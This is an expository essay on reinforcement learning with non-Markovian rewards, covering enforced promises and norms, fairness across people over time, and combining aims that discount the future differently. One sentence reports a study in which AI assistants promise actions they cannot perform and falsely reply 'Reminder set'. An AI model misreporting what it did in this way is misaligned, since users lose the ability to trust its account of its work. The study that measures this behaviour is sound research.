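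Paying a price also differs from compensating someone for a breached obligation, because a customer who pays the asking price has done nothing wrong. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) discusses duties that arise when an agent violates another duty, such as a duty to compensate B after refusing to help. Even if the agent meets the secondary duty, the situation remains less than ideal. Rewards can reproduce this ranking, with −3 for keeping the promise, −5 for breaking it and compensating B, and −8 for breaking it and doing nothing. But they can't guarantee it. If breaking the promise lets the agent fill a rush order worth 2.5, breaking it and compensating B totals −2.5, which ranks above keeping it.

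In practice, a large enough penalty may be enough to make A keep its promises. If no rush order is worth more than 50, a penalty of 54 makes A keep every promise it can, and an observer at step 10 could not tell whether A was avoiding a penalty or honoring an obligation. More generally, if all other rewards lie between two known limits, one refusal can gain at most the difference between those limits divided by 1 − γ, and any larger penalty outweighs that gain.

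In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute the smallest penalties that enforce an agent's norms. In their game, a merchant has to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. Penalties of 15.5 and 57.5 were enough to enforce both norms in that order of priority. The computation for one small map took about two and a half hours and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

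I think the reply is right about step 10 when the designer knows the largest temptation, but much weaker about step 0. Suppose A already knows at step 0 that it won't be able to carry B's parcel. Discounting reduces the penalty of 54 to 18.8 at the time of the promise, so A will promise in bad faith to get help worth 20. To prevent this, the penalty has to be at least 2.9 times the value of the help, or 194 times for a promise due at step 50.

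Accidents cause the opposite problem. If A has a 1% chance of breaking down before step 10 and the penalty is 1,000, the promise carries an expected discounted penalty of about 4.5. A will then turn down help worth 4, even though the exchange was fair. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes the extreme case of a self-driving car that stays in the garage because avoiding collisions has strict priority and every trip carries some risk.

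Another option is to take compliance out of the sum. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to check each action against a set of norms and records violations as a separate reward. One of the methods tested ranks this reward above the agent's ordinary goal, and Neufeld found that the approach worked whatever the size of the punishment. Under a strict ranking, A would never make a promise it knew it would break, but if there were a 1% chance of a breakdown, it would never promise at all. An earlier system removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices and picks the least bad one if none is allowed. Removing "refuse" at step 10 makes A keep its promise when it can, but does nothing about promises it can't keep.

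### Training agents to follow norms

There is a technical reason to punish violations rather than reward compliance. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example in which the merchant must not cut wood and earns a reward r for every step that doesn't violate this rule. At γ = 0.9, r has to be above 103.1 to make the merchant give up the wood. It also has to be below 60.0, or the merchant will stay in a dangerous area making hopeless attempts to escape, because every extra step earns another r. No value of r meets both conditions. A penalty for violations avoids the problem because prolonging the journey earns nothing.

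Separate penalties also help with secondary duties, which apply when an agent has broken a main duty. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) showed that a secondary duty has no effect if a designer combines it with the main duty in one temporal-logic specification. Once the agent breaks the main duty, it can't satisfy the specification whatever it does next. If each norm has its own penalty, the agent can still avoid a second penalty by complying with the secondary duty.

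Neufeld and colleagues' Pac-Man experiment is the most informative one for promises because one of its norms has a deadline. The agent has to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. An automaton tracks whether the agent has eaten one, and the network receives the automaton's state along with the features of the game. The agent receives a penalty if it misses the deadline. The researchers chose the penalties by trying 100 settings for each set of norms, then trained 20 agents and tested each on 10,000 games.

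With a standard algorithm called PPO, agents without the norm missed the deadline in 73% of games, and agents trained with it missed it in 6%. The average score fell only from 1,498 to 1,441. A ban on eating ghosts cut the number eaten from 3.6 per game to 0.005, but it lowered the score much more, to 839. As the penalty for eating ghosts rose, violations and scores both fell until they levelled off, as they would if the agent were weighing the penalty against the points it could gain by eating them.

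When both norms applied and the deadline took priority, PPO agents missed the deadline in 4% of games and ate about one ghost per game, the minimum needed to meet it. Agents trained with another algorithm, DQN, under the same penalties missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. Training may therefore fail to produce compliant agents even when the penalties make compliance optimal.

A promise is an obligation that an agent takes on by its own act, unlike the Pac-Man agent's obligation, which it did not choose. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) defines an obligation by a condition that triggers it, a condition that discharges it and a duration. A promise fits this definition, with the act of promising as the trigger.

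Little research in reinforcement learning studies promises directly, and most of the related work addresses neighbouring questions. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024), a principal motivates an agent by promising it a set amount of future value. The principal's policy uses that number to keep track of what it owes, and the paper shows how to make every promise match what the agent will receive without lowering the principal's own return. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) works out which rewards agents should commit to sharing. It leaves open how to enforce the commitment, but suggests reputation, legal contracts or self-executing code. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that AI assistants make to users in conversation. It measures how often an assistant promises something it has no means of doing, and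 separately counts replies such as "Reminder set" when the assistant has set no reminder.

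## Taking turns: fairness among people over time

A parent with two children, Alice and Bob, gives one of them a doughnut in each of two rounds. If the children take turns, each gets one. If the parent tosses a coin in each round, there is a 50% chance that one child gets both. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger version of this example to study fairness in a series of decisions.

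Suppose each doughnut is worth 1 to the child who gets it, with no discounting. The children's rewards add up to 2 whoever gets the doughnuts, so the sum is no higher when they take turns. A welfare function combines several people's totals into one number, and it need not be a sum. Nash welfare, for example, is the product of the totals. It is 1 if the children get one doughnut each and 0 if one child gets both, so its expected value is 1 for taking turns and 0.5 for tossing a coin for each doughnut.

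No other Markov reward solves the problem if the state contains only the round number. One policy is to toss a coin in every round. Another is to toss a coin once to decide who gets the first doughnut, then give the second to the other child. Under both policies, each child has a 50% chance of getting the doughnut in each round. The discounted counts m(s, a) are therefore identical, and so is the expected return under every Markov reward, for any γ. Yet the second policy always gives each child one doughnut, while the first does so only half the time.

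The parent could fix the order in advance and reward "Alice in round 1, Bob in round 2". That works as long as the round number shows whose turn it is. If Bob is sometimes out of the room when his turn comes, the parent has to know who got the earlier doughnuts.

### Fair chances and fair shares

Taking turns and tossing coins give the same expected totals, one doughnut per child. Their welfare scores can still differ, depending on whether the parent applies the welfare function before or after averaging over chance. The table shows both calculations and includes the case of a single doughnut.

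| Policy | Product of expected totals | Expected product of totals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two doughnuts, taking turns | 1 | 1 |
| Two doughnuts, a coin toss each round | 1 | 0.5 |
| One doughnut, given to Alice | 0 | 0 |
| One doughnut, a coin toss | 0.25 | 0 |

The middle column measures whether the children's chances are fair, and the right-hand column measures whether their actual shares are fair. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) draws this distinction for agents with several rewards. Mongin and Pivato (2018) draw a similar one in welfare economics, between judging preferences ex ante (before uncertainty is resolved) and ex post (afterwards).

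With only one doughnut, the shares cannot be equal, but many parents would still toss a coin rather than hand it to Alice. *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* traces this example to Diamond (1967) and Machina (1989). The preference violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that if the parent doesn't mind which child gets the doughnut, a coin toss can't be better than giving it to either one. A parent who wants a coin toss for one doughnut and turns for two cares about both columns, and neither calculation alone captures that.

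### When several rewards can become one

Now suppose each child has a separate reward, R₁ for Alice and R₂ for Bob, and let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under them. The parent ranks policies by a rule that uses only J₁ and J₂. Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 1) that if a single Markov reward reproduces this ranking, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ also reproduces it. The same is true for any finite number of people.

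The proof relies on every expected return being linear in the counts m. If two policies have the same J₁ and J₂, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have the same expected return J under the single reward. Since J is linear and cannot change while J₁ and J₂ stay fixed, it must be a combination of them, and the coefficients are the weights.

Ranking policies by the smaller of J₁ and J₂, which favors the worst-off person, fails this test. If the parent has one doughnut and gives it to Alice with probability p, the smaller expected share rises to ½ at p = ½ and then falls. A weighted sum, w₁p + w₂(1 − p), is a straight line, so it is either highest at one end or the same everywhere. Skalse and Abate find only one exception, when the same person has the lowest return under every policy, because that person's reward is then the whole objective.

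Adjusting the weights is therefore a poor way to make an agent fair. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical delivery company whose agent neglects some locations. When the engineers raise the weights for those locations, the agent starts neglecting others. In the paper's taxi simulation, no set of weights led to deliveries on every route.

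Theorem 1 is close to a result that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that a group and each of its members have utility functions over a finite set of outcomes. He also assumed that if each member's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, so is the group's. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Theorem 1, histories take the place of outcomes and returns take the place of utilities. Skalse and Abate had to extend the result because there can be infinitely many histories, and because policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

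### Is a weighted sum enough after all?

Some people take Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to use only a weighted sum of people's utilities. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, argues that equality is good only because people are risk-averse, and that their utility functions already reflect that aversion. On this view, adding a separate term for equality risks a choice that everyone would reject.

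An example from Fan and colleagues shows how this can happen, although they use it to argue for expected Nash welfare. The first policy gives a reward of 1 to one of two people, chosen with equal probability, and nothing to the other. The second gives each person slightly less than 0.5 for certain. Expected Nash welfare favours the second policy, but both people have a higher expected reward under the first.

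How strong the objection is depends on what the numbers measure. If they are utilities that already reflect each person's attitude to risk, both people would choose the gamble, and it is hard to justify overruling them. If they are amounts of something, such as doughnuts or doses, both people may well prefer the certain share.

But even someone who accepts the objection needs more than a Markov reward on the original states. Suppose a child's utility is the square root of the number of doughnuts the child gets. The sum of utilities is 2 if the children take turns, and averages about 1.71 if a coin toss decides who gets each doughnut, because a child's second doughnut adds only 0.41. The reward for giving Alice a doughnut therefore depends on how many she has already had. Harsanyi's argument restricts how to combine people's utilities, but it doesn't require each person's utility to be additive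 over time.

### What memory costs

State augmentation can supply the missing totals. In another example from Fan and colleagues, one of n people, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1, and the agent then chooses one person to leave out while everyone else gets 1. An agent that remembers who was lucky can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with 1. A stationary policy picks the right person with probability 1/n, and otherwise someone ends up with nothing, which makes the Nash welfare zero. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, which approaches zero as the group grows.

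Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, stores a separate estimate of future reward for each person. The agent adds these estimates to what each person has received so far, then picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The estimates converge, but the resulting policy may not be optimal. Fan and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the maximum Nash welfare is computationally hard, because the problem includes dividing indivisible goods among people as a special case.

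After training, an agent with an ordinary reward and a fixed policy no longer needs to observe rewards, but an agent that acts on its memory of how much reward each person has received still does. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that providing these rewards can be expensive for robots, since laboratories may measure them with motion capture or thermal cameras that are unavailable elsewhere.

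They suggest substituting a learned model of the reward, but the agent must use it during training. In their example, chance gives two objectives (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the agent then chooses one of the same two pairs. The aim is to maximise the smaller total. An agent that sees the first reward can always achieve 4. A reward model would predict the average, (2, 2), which does not show which objective is behind, so an agent relying on it would average only 2. If a safe route worth (3, 3) is also available, that agent should take it, but it would not have learned to do so if it had been trained with the true rewards.

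### Fair at the end or fair throughout

Equal final totals can hide long periods of inequality. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. One plan supplies A first and then B, while the other supplies both every month. The table shows the doses each country has received so far, in thousands.

| End of month | A first: country A | A first: country B | Both monthly: country A | Both monthly: country B |
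| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Sending the doses to one country at a time may be cheaper, but people in B wait two months for protection. Alamdari and colleagues define four ways to decide when to assess fairness:

- Long-term fairness depends only on the situation at the end, so the two plans tie.
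- Periodic fairness depends on the situation at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness depends on the situation after every step.
- Bounded fairness depends on the situation whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses.

If the score is the smaller country's total, averaged over the four months, supplying A first scores 15,000 and supplying both scores 25,000.

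Fairness can be checked too often. If Alice goes first, she is bound to be ahead after the first doughnut, so a parent who demands equality at every step asks for the impossible. Checking after every second doughnut makes more sense. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the same framework to an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, a check counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of restaurant. The final score is the product of these counts across all friends and checks, so a friend can't be ignored for the first ten dinners and compensated later.

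A designer may want the opposite, so that an early disadvantage and a later advantage cancel out. Scoring each month separately doesn't record who was behind. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also add up, over time, how far each party is ahead of or behind the average. Under the plan that supplies A first, A is ahead of the average by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses in the four months, a total of 40,000. Equal totals in month 4 don't cancel this, and B would have to be ahead for a while to bring it back to zero.

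COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

### Learning to share with FairQCM

An agent needs enough memory to compute a measure of how each person is doing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finite memory is enough exactly when this measure takes finitely many values and a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to each value. An unlimited count of doughnuts fails this condition, like the unlimited count of favours in the previous section. If the process stops after a known number of steps, the count has a limit, so the agent can store it.

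FairQCM, short for Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories, applies the counterfactual method for reward machines to stored totals. When Alice gets her fourth doughnut, the algorithm also updates its estimates for cases in which she had already received four or five. It must choose these alternative memories before it sees the outcome of the action, because if it generated extra experiences only after lucky outcomes, those outcomes would look more common than they are. Under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the tabular version of FairQCM converges to the optimal values.

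Alamdari and colleagues tested a neural-network version in a simulated doughnut shop with five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8 at every step, and the shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. A doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted and earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is the sum of log(doughnuts so far + 1) over the customers, which is highest for a given number of doughnuts when the shares are even. FairQCM added as many as 32 counterfactual experiences per step. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes, it achieved higher Nash welfare than agents that stored the full totals, stored only each customer's lead over the worst-off, or learned what to remember with a recurrent network. The recurrent network learned to avoid waste faster than the others.

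In the second test, a bank lends to four people in two groups. Credit scores start at 0.5 in one group and 0.9 in the other. A repaid loan raises a person's score by 0.1 and a default lowers it by 0.1. The reward is the negative of the difference between the numbers of loans the two groups have received, with large penalties for lending to someone who did not apply and for missing a 10% profit margin. All the agents met the profit target over 40 steps, and FairQCM had the best fairness score.

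Both tests are small. In the doughnut shop, FairQCM trained on batches of 2,048 experiences, while the agents with explicit memory but no counterfactuals used batches of 64, so some of FairQCM's advantage may come from the larger batches.

Equal numbers of loans are also only one idea of fairness in lending. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses "long-term fairness" for a setting where decisions change the population and a lender can steer it towards states where being fair requires less sacrifice. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) stores a history of job applicants, hiring decisions and feedback on whether those decisions were correct, so that an agent can compare error rates as well as totals.

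### Discounting the past

Totals keep growing for as long as the agent runs. If a person can receive at most u_max per step, the total after t steps can be as high as t × u_max. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose shrinking the stored total at every step before adding the new reward:

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here γₚ is a discount factor for the past, separate from the γ that discounts future rewards. However long the process lasts, the stored total cannot exceed u_max(1 + γₚ + γₚ² + …) = u_max/(1 − γₚ). At γₚ = 0.99 and u_max = 1, the limit is 100, and a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. Setting γₚ to 1 gives perfect recall, and setting it to 0 leaves only the current step. Storing an average would also keep the number small, but the agent would also have to track how many steps the average covers, which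 is a growing number.

Even a bounded memory can have far too many possible values for a table. With ten people and 10,000 steps, totals rounded to whole numbers have about 10⁴⁰ combinations under perfect recall and 10²⁰ at γₚ = 0.99. In practice, the main benefit of the bound is probably that it keeps a neural network's inputs within a fixed range.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten people and two indivisible resources per step. Most people valued a resource between 0 and 1, but two always valued it between 0.8 and 1, so an agent optimising only for the current step would keep favouring them. The reward weighted the change in welfare, calculated from the stored totals, at 90% and immediate value at 10%. Kumar and Yeoh trained PPO agents for a million steps, with episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated each setting ten times.

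Agents with perfect recall did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than agents with no memory. Agents that discounted the past still learned to share. A past discount factor of γₚ = 0.9 was enough when the aim was Nash welfare, but agents needed γₚ = 0.99 to learn to help the worst-off person. This is because the reward changes only when that person's total does, and agents need a longer memory to learn from such a sparse signal.

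I think this is good evidence against giving a network raw totals over long periods, but weaker evidence against perfect recall itself. The experiment did not test a memory that stores only how far each person is ahead of the worst-off, which one of the agents in the doughnut shop used. If the agent's aim depends only on these gaps, they are all it needs to remember, and they stay small as long as it shares fairly. A million steps is also only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, which gives an agent few chances to learn how to act when the totals are large.

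### The latecomer

Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral reason to discount the past. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and gets all ten doughnuts, and then Bob arrives. An agent that has perfect recall and helps the worst-off child gives Bob the next ten. Alice could fairly complain, since she took nothing from Bob while he was away. If the agent instead discounts the past at γₚ = 0.9, Bob gets the next five doughnuts, then the children alternate and Alice stays five ahead.

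But the calculation is the same if Bob was there all along and the parent refused to give him anything. After 100 rounds of this, Bob gets seven doughnuts in a row to make up for Alice's 100 if γₚ = 0.9, and 49 if γₚ = 0.99. The longer the mistreatment lasts, the smaller the share the agent makes up for, and at γₚ = 0.9 the compensation never exceeds seven doughnuts.

Kumar and Yeoh cite research showing that people judge distant events less harshly and forgive old wrongs more easily. This research explains why discounting the past might feel natural, but it does not show that victims of old wrongs have weaker claims. Kumar and Yeoh consider perfect recall especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting historical disparities is crucial.

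Recording who was present solves the latecomer problem more directly. If the parent starts both counts at zero when Bob arrives, the rounds Alice spent alone don't count against her, and any later round in which the parent passes Bob over still counts in full. Beyond the totals, the parent only has to remember who has joined. Discounting the past may still be necessary to make learning feasible, but γₚ is then a compromise made for the sake of the algorithm, and the designer should consider how much past unfairness would be forgotten when choosing it.

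### Sharing computers

Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, study groups that pool resources such as computing power. They base each member's claim on what it has lent rather than on how little it has received. In one example, three members each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. Two of them want two units every round, and the third wants nothing until the last round, when it wants six. Helping the worst-off member in each round separately gives totals of 4, 4 and 1 units. If the third member instead earns a credit for each unit it lends and can reclaim those units later, all three get 3.

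They compared several rules using records from a Google computing cluster, with 50 simulated members and 500 rounds of 15 minutes each. None of the rules uses reinforcement learning, but the demands are realistic. The table gives the ratio of the lowest total to the highest, after adjusting for each member's contribution, and the share of members who would have done better by keeping their own resources.

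| Rule | Lowest total ÷ highest total | Worse off than without sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 0.08 | 0% |
| Equalise all past totals | 0.40 | 35.8% |
| Lending credits | 0.26 | 0% |

Equalising past totals made the members most equal on this measure but left more than a third of them worse off than if they had stayed out of the pool. Their losses were small, averaging about 4% for the worst-affected member in a run, but a member who loses by sharing has a reason to leave. Lending credits avoided these losses and still produced much more equal totals than the rule with no memory. Under a lending-credit rule, Bob would have no claim on doughnuts that Alice received before he joined, although Zahedi and Freeman's model assumes a fixed group.

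Any rule that depends on the past can also give people a reason to misreport what they need. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can treat members anonymously, waste nothing, honour lending credits and always make honest reporting the best strategy. In their proof, a member who needs one unit in the first round claims to need none. The member goes without that unit but gains a larger claim on later ones, which raises the member's total over five rounds from 4 to 4.5.

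## Work and play: combining aims that discount the future differently

The weighted sums in the previous section used the same discount factor for everyone's rewards. But people discount the future at different rates, and one person discounts different aims at different rates. Most of the pleasure of an evening off comes that evening, while the benefits of work may take years to arrive. A single Markov reward may be unable to reproduce even an unweighted sum of two Markov rewards with different discount factors.

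Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that chooses every day between work and play. The world has only one state. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted with γ = 0.5, and a day of work gives a reward of 0.3, discounted with γ = 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted totals for play and work.

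| Plan | Play total | Work total | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the agent discounts from that day instead. Play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it puts off work for another day. It does the same every day and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

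No Markov reward with a fixed γ can make "play once, then work forever" the best plan in a world with one state. Such a reward gives each action the same value every day, so the action with the higher reward is always best. If the rewards are equal, all plans tie. Using γ = 0.9 for both aims would make the agent consistent, but it would play every day, because the reward for play is 0.5 and the reward for work is only 0.3.

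### Why the discount factors have to be equal

Pitis proves a general impossibility theorem about combining several preferences into one. It rests on four conditions:

- Expected utility: the separate preferences and the combined one all rank gambles by their expected value.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow.
- Pareto indifference: if two options tie under every separate preference, they tie under the combined one.
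- Arbitrary individual preferences: the method works for any separate preferences, whatever their discount factors, and each of them has some influence.

No combined preference meets all four, provided there are at least three policies and none is a random mixture of the other two.

The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant. Dynamic consistency gives the combined value a Bellman equation with its own discount factor, g. Now take two possible futures that start tomorrow, after the same action today. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their values under the two aims, as measured tomorrow. Today's rewards cancel, so the combined difference as measured today is

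w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

if the agent discounts each aim before adding them, and

g(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

if it adds them before discounting. The two results have to agree for every pair of futures. A pair with D₂ = 0 gives γ₁ = g, and a pair with D₁ = 0 gives γ₂ = g, so the two discount factors must be equal.

Gambles supply the necessary pairs. Here are three possible futures for the procrastinating agent:

| From tomorrow | Play total | Work total |
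| --- | --- | --- |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 50% chance of playing forever, 50% of working forever | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% chance of playing forever, 90% of working forever | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The even gamble has the same play total as playing once, but its work total is 1.2 lower. Measured from a day earlier, that gap is 0.9 × 1.2, so g must be 0.9. The 10% gamble has the same work total as playing once, but its play total is 0.4 lower. Measured from a day earlier, that gap is 0.5 × 0.4, so g must be 0.5.

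Economists have found the same conflict in groups whose members discount differently. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) credits Jackson and Yariv (2015) and Millner and Heal (2018) with showing that methods that respect both unanimous opinions and diverse discount rates are generally inconsistent over time. The alternative is to use one member's discount rate for everyone. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that if a group chooses only between single payments on known dates, any discount rate between its members' lowest and highest respects their unanimous preferences. If the dates are uncertain, a group that keeps to expected discounted utility has to adopt one member's rate.

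### Letting the weights change

Pitis's repair gives up fixed weights. At every step, the agent multiplies each aim's weight by that aim's own discount factor. If both weights start at 1, the first three days look like this:

| Day | Play weight | Work weight | Weighted reward for play | Weighted reward for work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
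| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

On day 2, working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. The agent therefore starts work as planned. It never goes back to playing, because the play weight keeps falling faster than the work weight.

Only the ratio of the weights affects the choice on a given day, so the designer can rescale them together. Dividing both by 0.9 at each step keeps the work weight at 1 and multiplies the play weight by 5/9. The agent then maximises an ordinary discounted sum with γ = 0.9, in which work always gives a reward of 0.3 and play gives 0.5, then 0.28, then 0.15. The reward is Markov once the state includes the current play weight. In general, this method adds one number per aim to the state, which is far less than a record of the whole history.

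With fixed discount factors, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so a step counter could replace them. They don't record whether the agent has had its day of play, so if something forces it to work on day 1, it will still work on day 2. The numbers carry more information than a step count when an aim's discount factor depends on the state and action, which Pitis's results also allow.

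The repair does not determine the combined discount factor g. A designer could set it to the highest individual factor, as in the rescaling above, or choose it so that the weights always add up to 1. Pitis treats the choice as a normative question and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

### Plans that later selves abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people who are free to reconsider a spending plan will keep to it if everything turns out as they expected. He proved that when the weight people give to a pleasure depends on how far away it is, their plans survive reconsideration only if they discount at a constant rate. Such a weight changes as the date approaches, unlike a reason tied to the date itself, such as looking forward to champagne on a certain day because it is your birthday.

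The procrastinator discounts each aim at a constant rate, but the combined discount rate falls as the delay grows. If a reward counts equally towards both aims, its average weight after zero, one, two and three steps is 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.43. The first step of delay removes 30% of the weight, and the third removes 19% of what remains.

Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), has the same pattern. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that it describes discounting by people, rats and pigeons better than a constant rate does.

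Strotz described two ways to deal with the conflict. One is precommitment, which prevents or penalizes abandoning the plan. Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. On day 1, the procrastinator would give up as much as 2.20 (3.20 − 1.00) for a binding commitment. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those that later selves will follow.

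Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give versions of these ideas for reinforcement learning. In their example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit at the step after that is 30. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home. They distinguish three types of policy:

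- A resolute policy keeps to the original plan, so the agent joins and exercises.
- A naïve policy ignores the coming change of preference, so the agent joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated policy anticipates the change, so the agent never joins.

With exponential discounting, all three are the same as an ordinary optimal policy. With other discount curves, a resolute policy may have to depend on the time as well as the state.

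Foresight alone doesn't help the procrastinator. A sophisticated agent that looks only at the current state also plays forever, because play is worth more today whatever the agent expects to do later. Memory can help if the agent expects that one more day of play would end its work for good. Working is then worth 3.00 and playing 1.00, so it works. This fails if there is a known last day, because on that day there is no future work left to protect.

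Pitis's repair produces an agent that keeps to its plan even when its preferences change. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice" and defended it as rational, and the procrastinator is a good case for it. If the agent keeps to its plan, its future is worth 3.20 on day 1 and 3.00 on every later day, compared with only 1.00 every day if it follows its preference of the moment. The later selves benefit from the plan too, even though each would like one more day of play.

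Resoluteness is harder to defend when the later self gains nothing from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and the money arrives before the time to drink it. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that someone who did well to adopt the plan should go through with it, though many people find this absurd. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, rejects the requirement that choices be consistent over time, on the view that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker.

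Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended consistency in a different setting, where people's preferences over gambles violate expected utility theory. The parent with a single doughnut would rather toss a coin between Alice and Bob than give it to Alice outright. If Alice wins the toss, a parent who ignores the past will want to toss again. On Machina's view, risks that people have already borne still count, so the parent can give Alice the doughnut because Bob has had his chance. Pitis's changing weights also keep the agent consistent by letting the past affect its present choice.

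### Learning over many horizons

Fedus and colleagues built hyperbolic discounting into a learning agent. Their justification, which comes from the biologist Peter Sozou, treats γ as the chance of surviving each step. If the agent knows this chance, it should discount exponentially. If it considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, its expected chance of surviving t steps is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

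which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Their neural network learns separate Q-values for several discount factors, then combines them to approximate the hyperbolic curve. Learning over several horizons at once also turned out to be useful in itself. It often improved the results of Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games, whether or not the agent discounted hyperbolically.

An agent that is uncertain about its survival has reason to use the hyperbolic curve at the start, but not to restart it at every step, because having survived for a while is evidence that the danger is low. In the earlier choice between 10 at step 5 and 15 at step 6, an agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) plans to wait, then changes its mind because it restarts the curve. But once it has reached step 5, its chance of surviving one more step is (1/7)/(1/6), or 6/7, so waiting is worth about 12.9 and it should keep to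 its plan. To learn from its survival, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible γ by that γ at every step, which is the same operation as Pitis's change of weights.

Later work, including *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has continued to study several horizons. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes learning the best policies for a range of discount factors together, so that users can see the consequences before they choose one. But research on agents with several objectives still commonly uses the same γ for every objective, as *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) does in its formal definition. This assumption excludes the differences in discounting that Pitis's theorem depends on.

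Different discount curves also make it harder to learn what people want by watching them. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person doesn't discount exponentially, even unlimited observations of her behaviour may not reveal enough about her rewards to determine the best policy for an agent that does discount exponentially. An assistant that watches someone skip the gym may therefore be unable to work out what that person would do if her preferences were consistent over time.

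### The first day's preferences

Pitis raises a serious objection to his own repair. Perfect consistency lets the first decision-maker's preferences control every later decision. After ten steps, the play weight is only (5/9)¹⁰, or about 0.3%, of the work weight. The agent will then turn down a day of play unless its reward exceeds 107, over 200 times the reward for play on day 1. An agent that restarted its discounting at each step would accept any reward above 0.3. If the steps are years and the decision-makers are generations, the first generation's preferences still determine how much later generations rest, long after the first generation has died.

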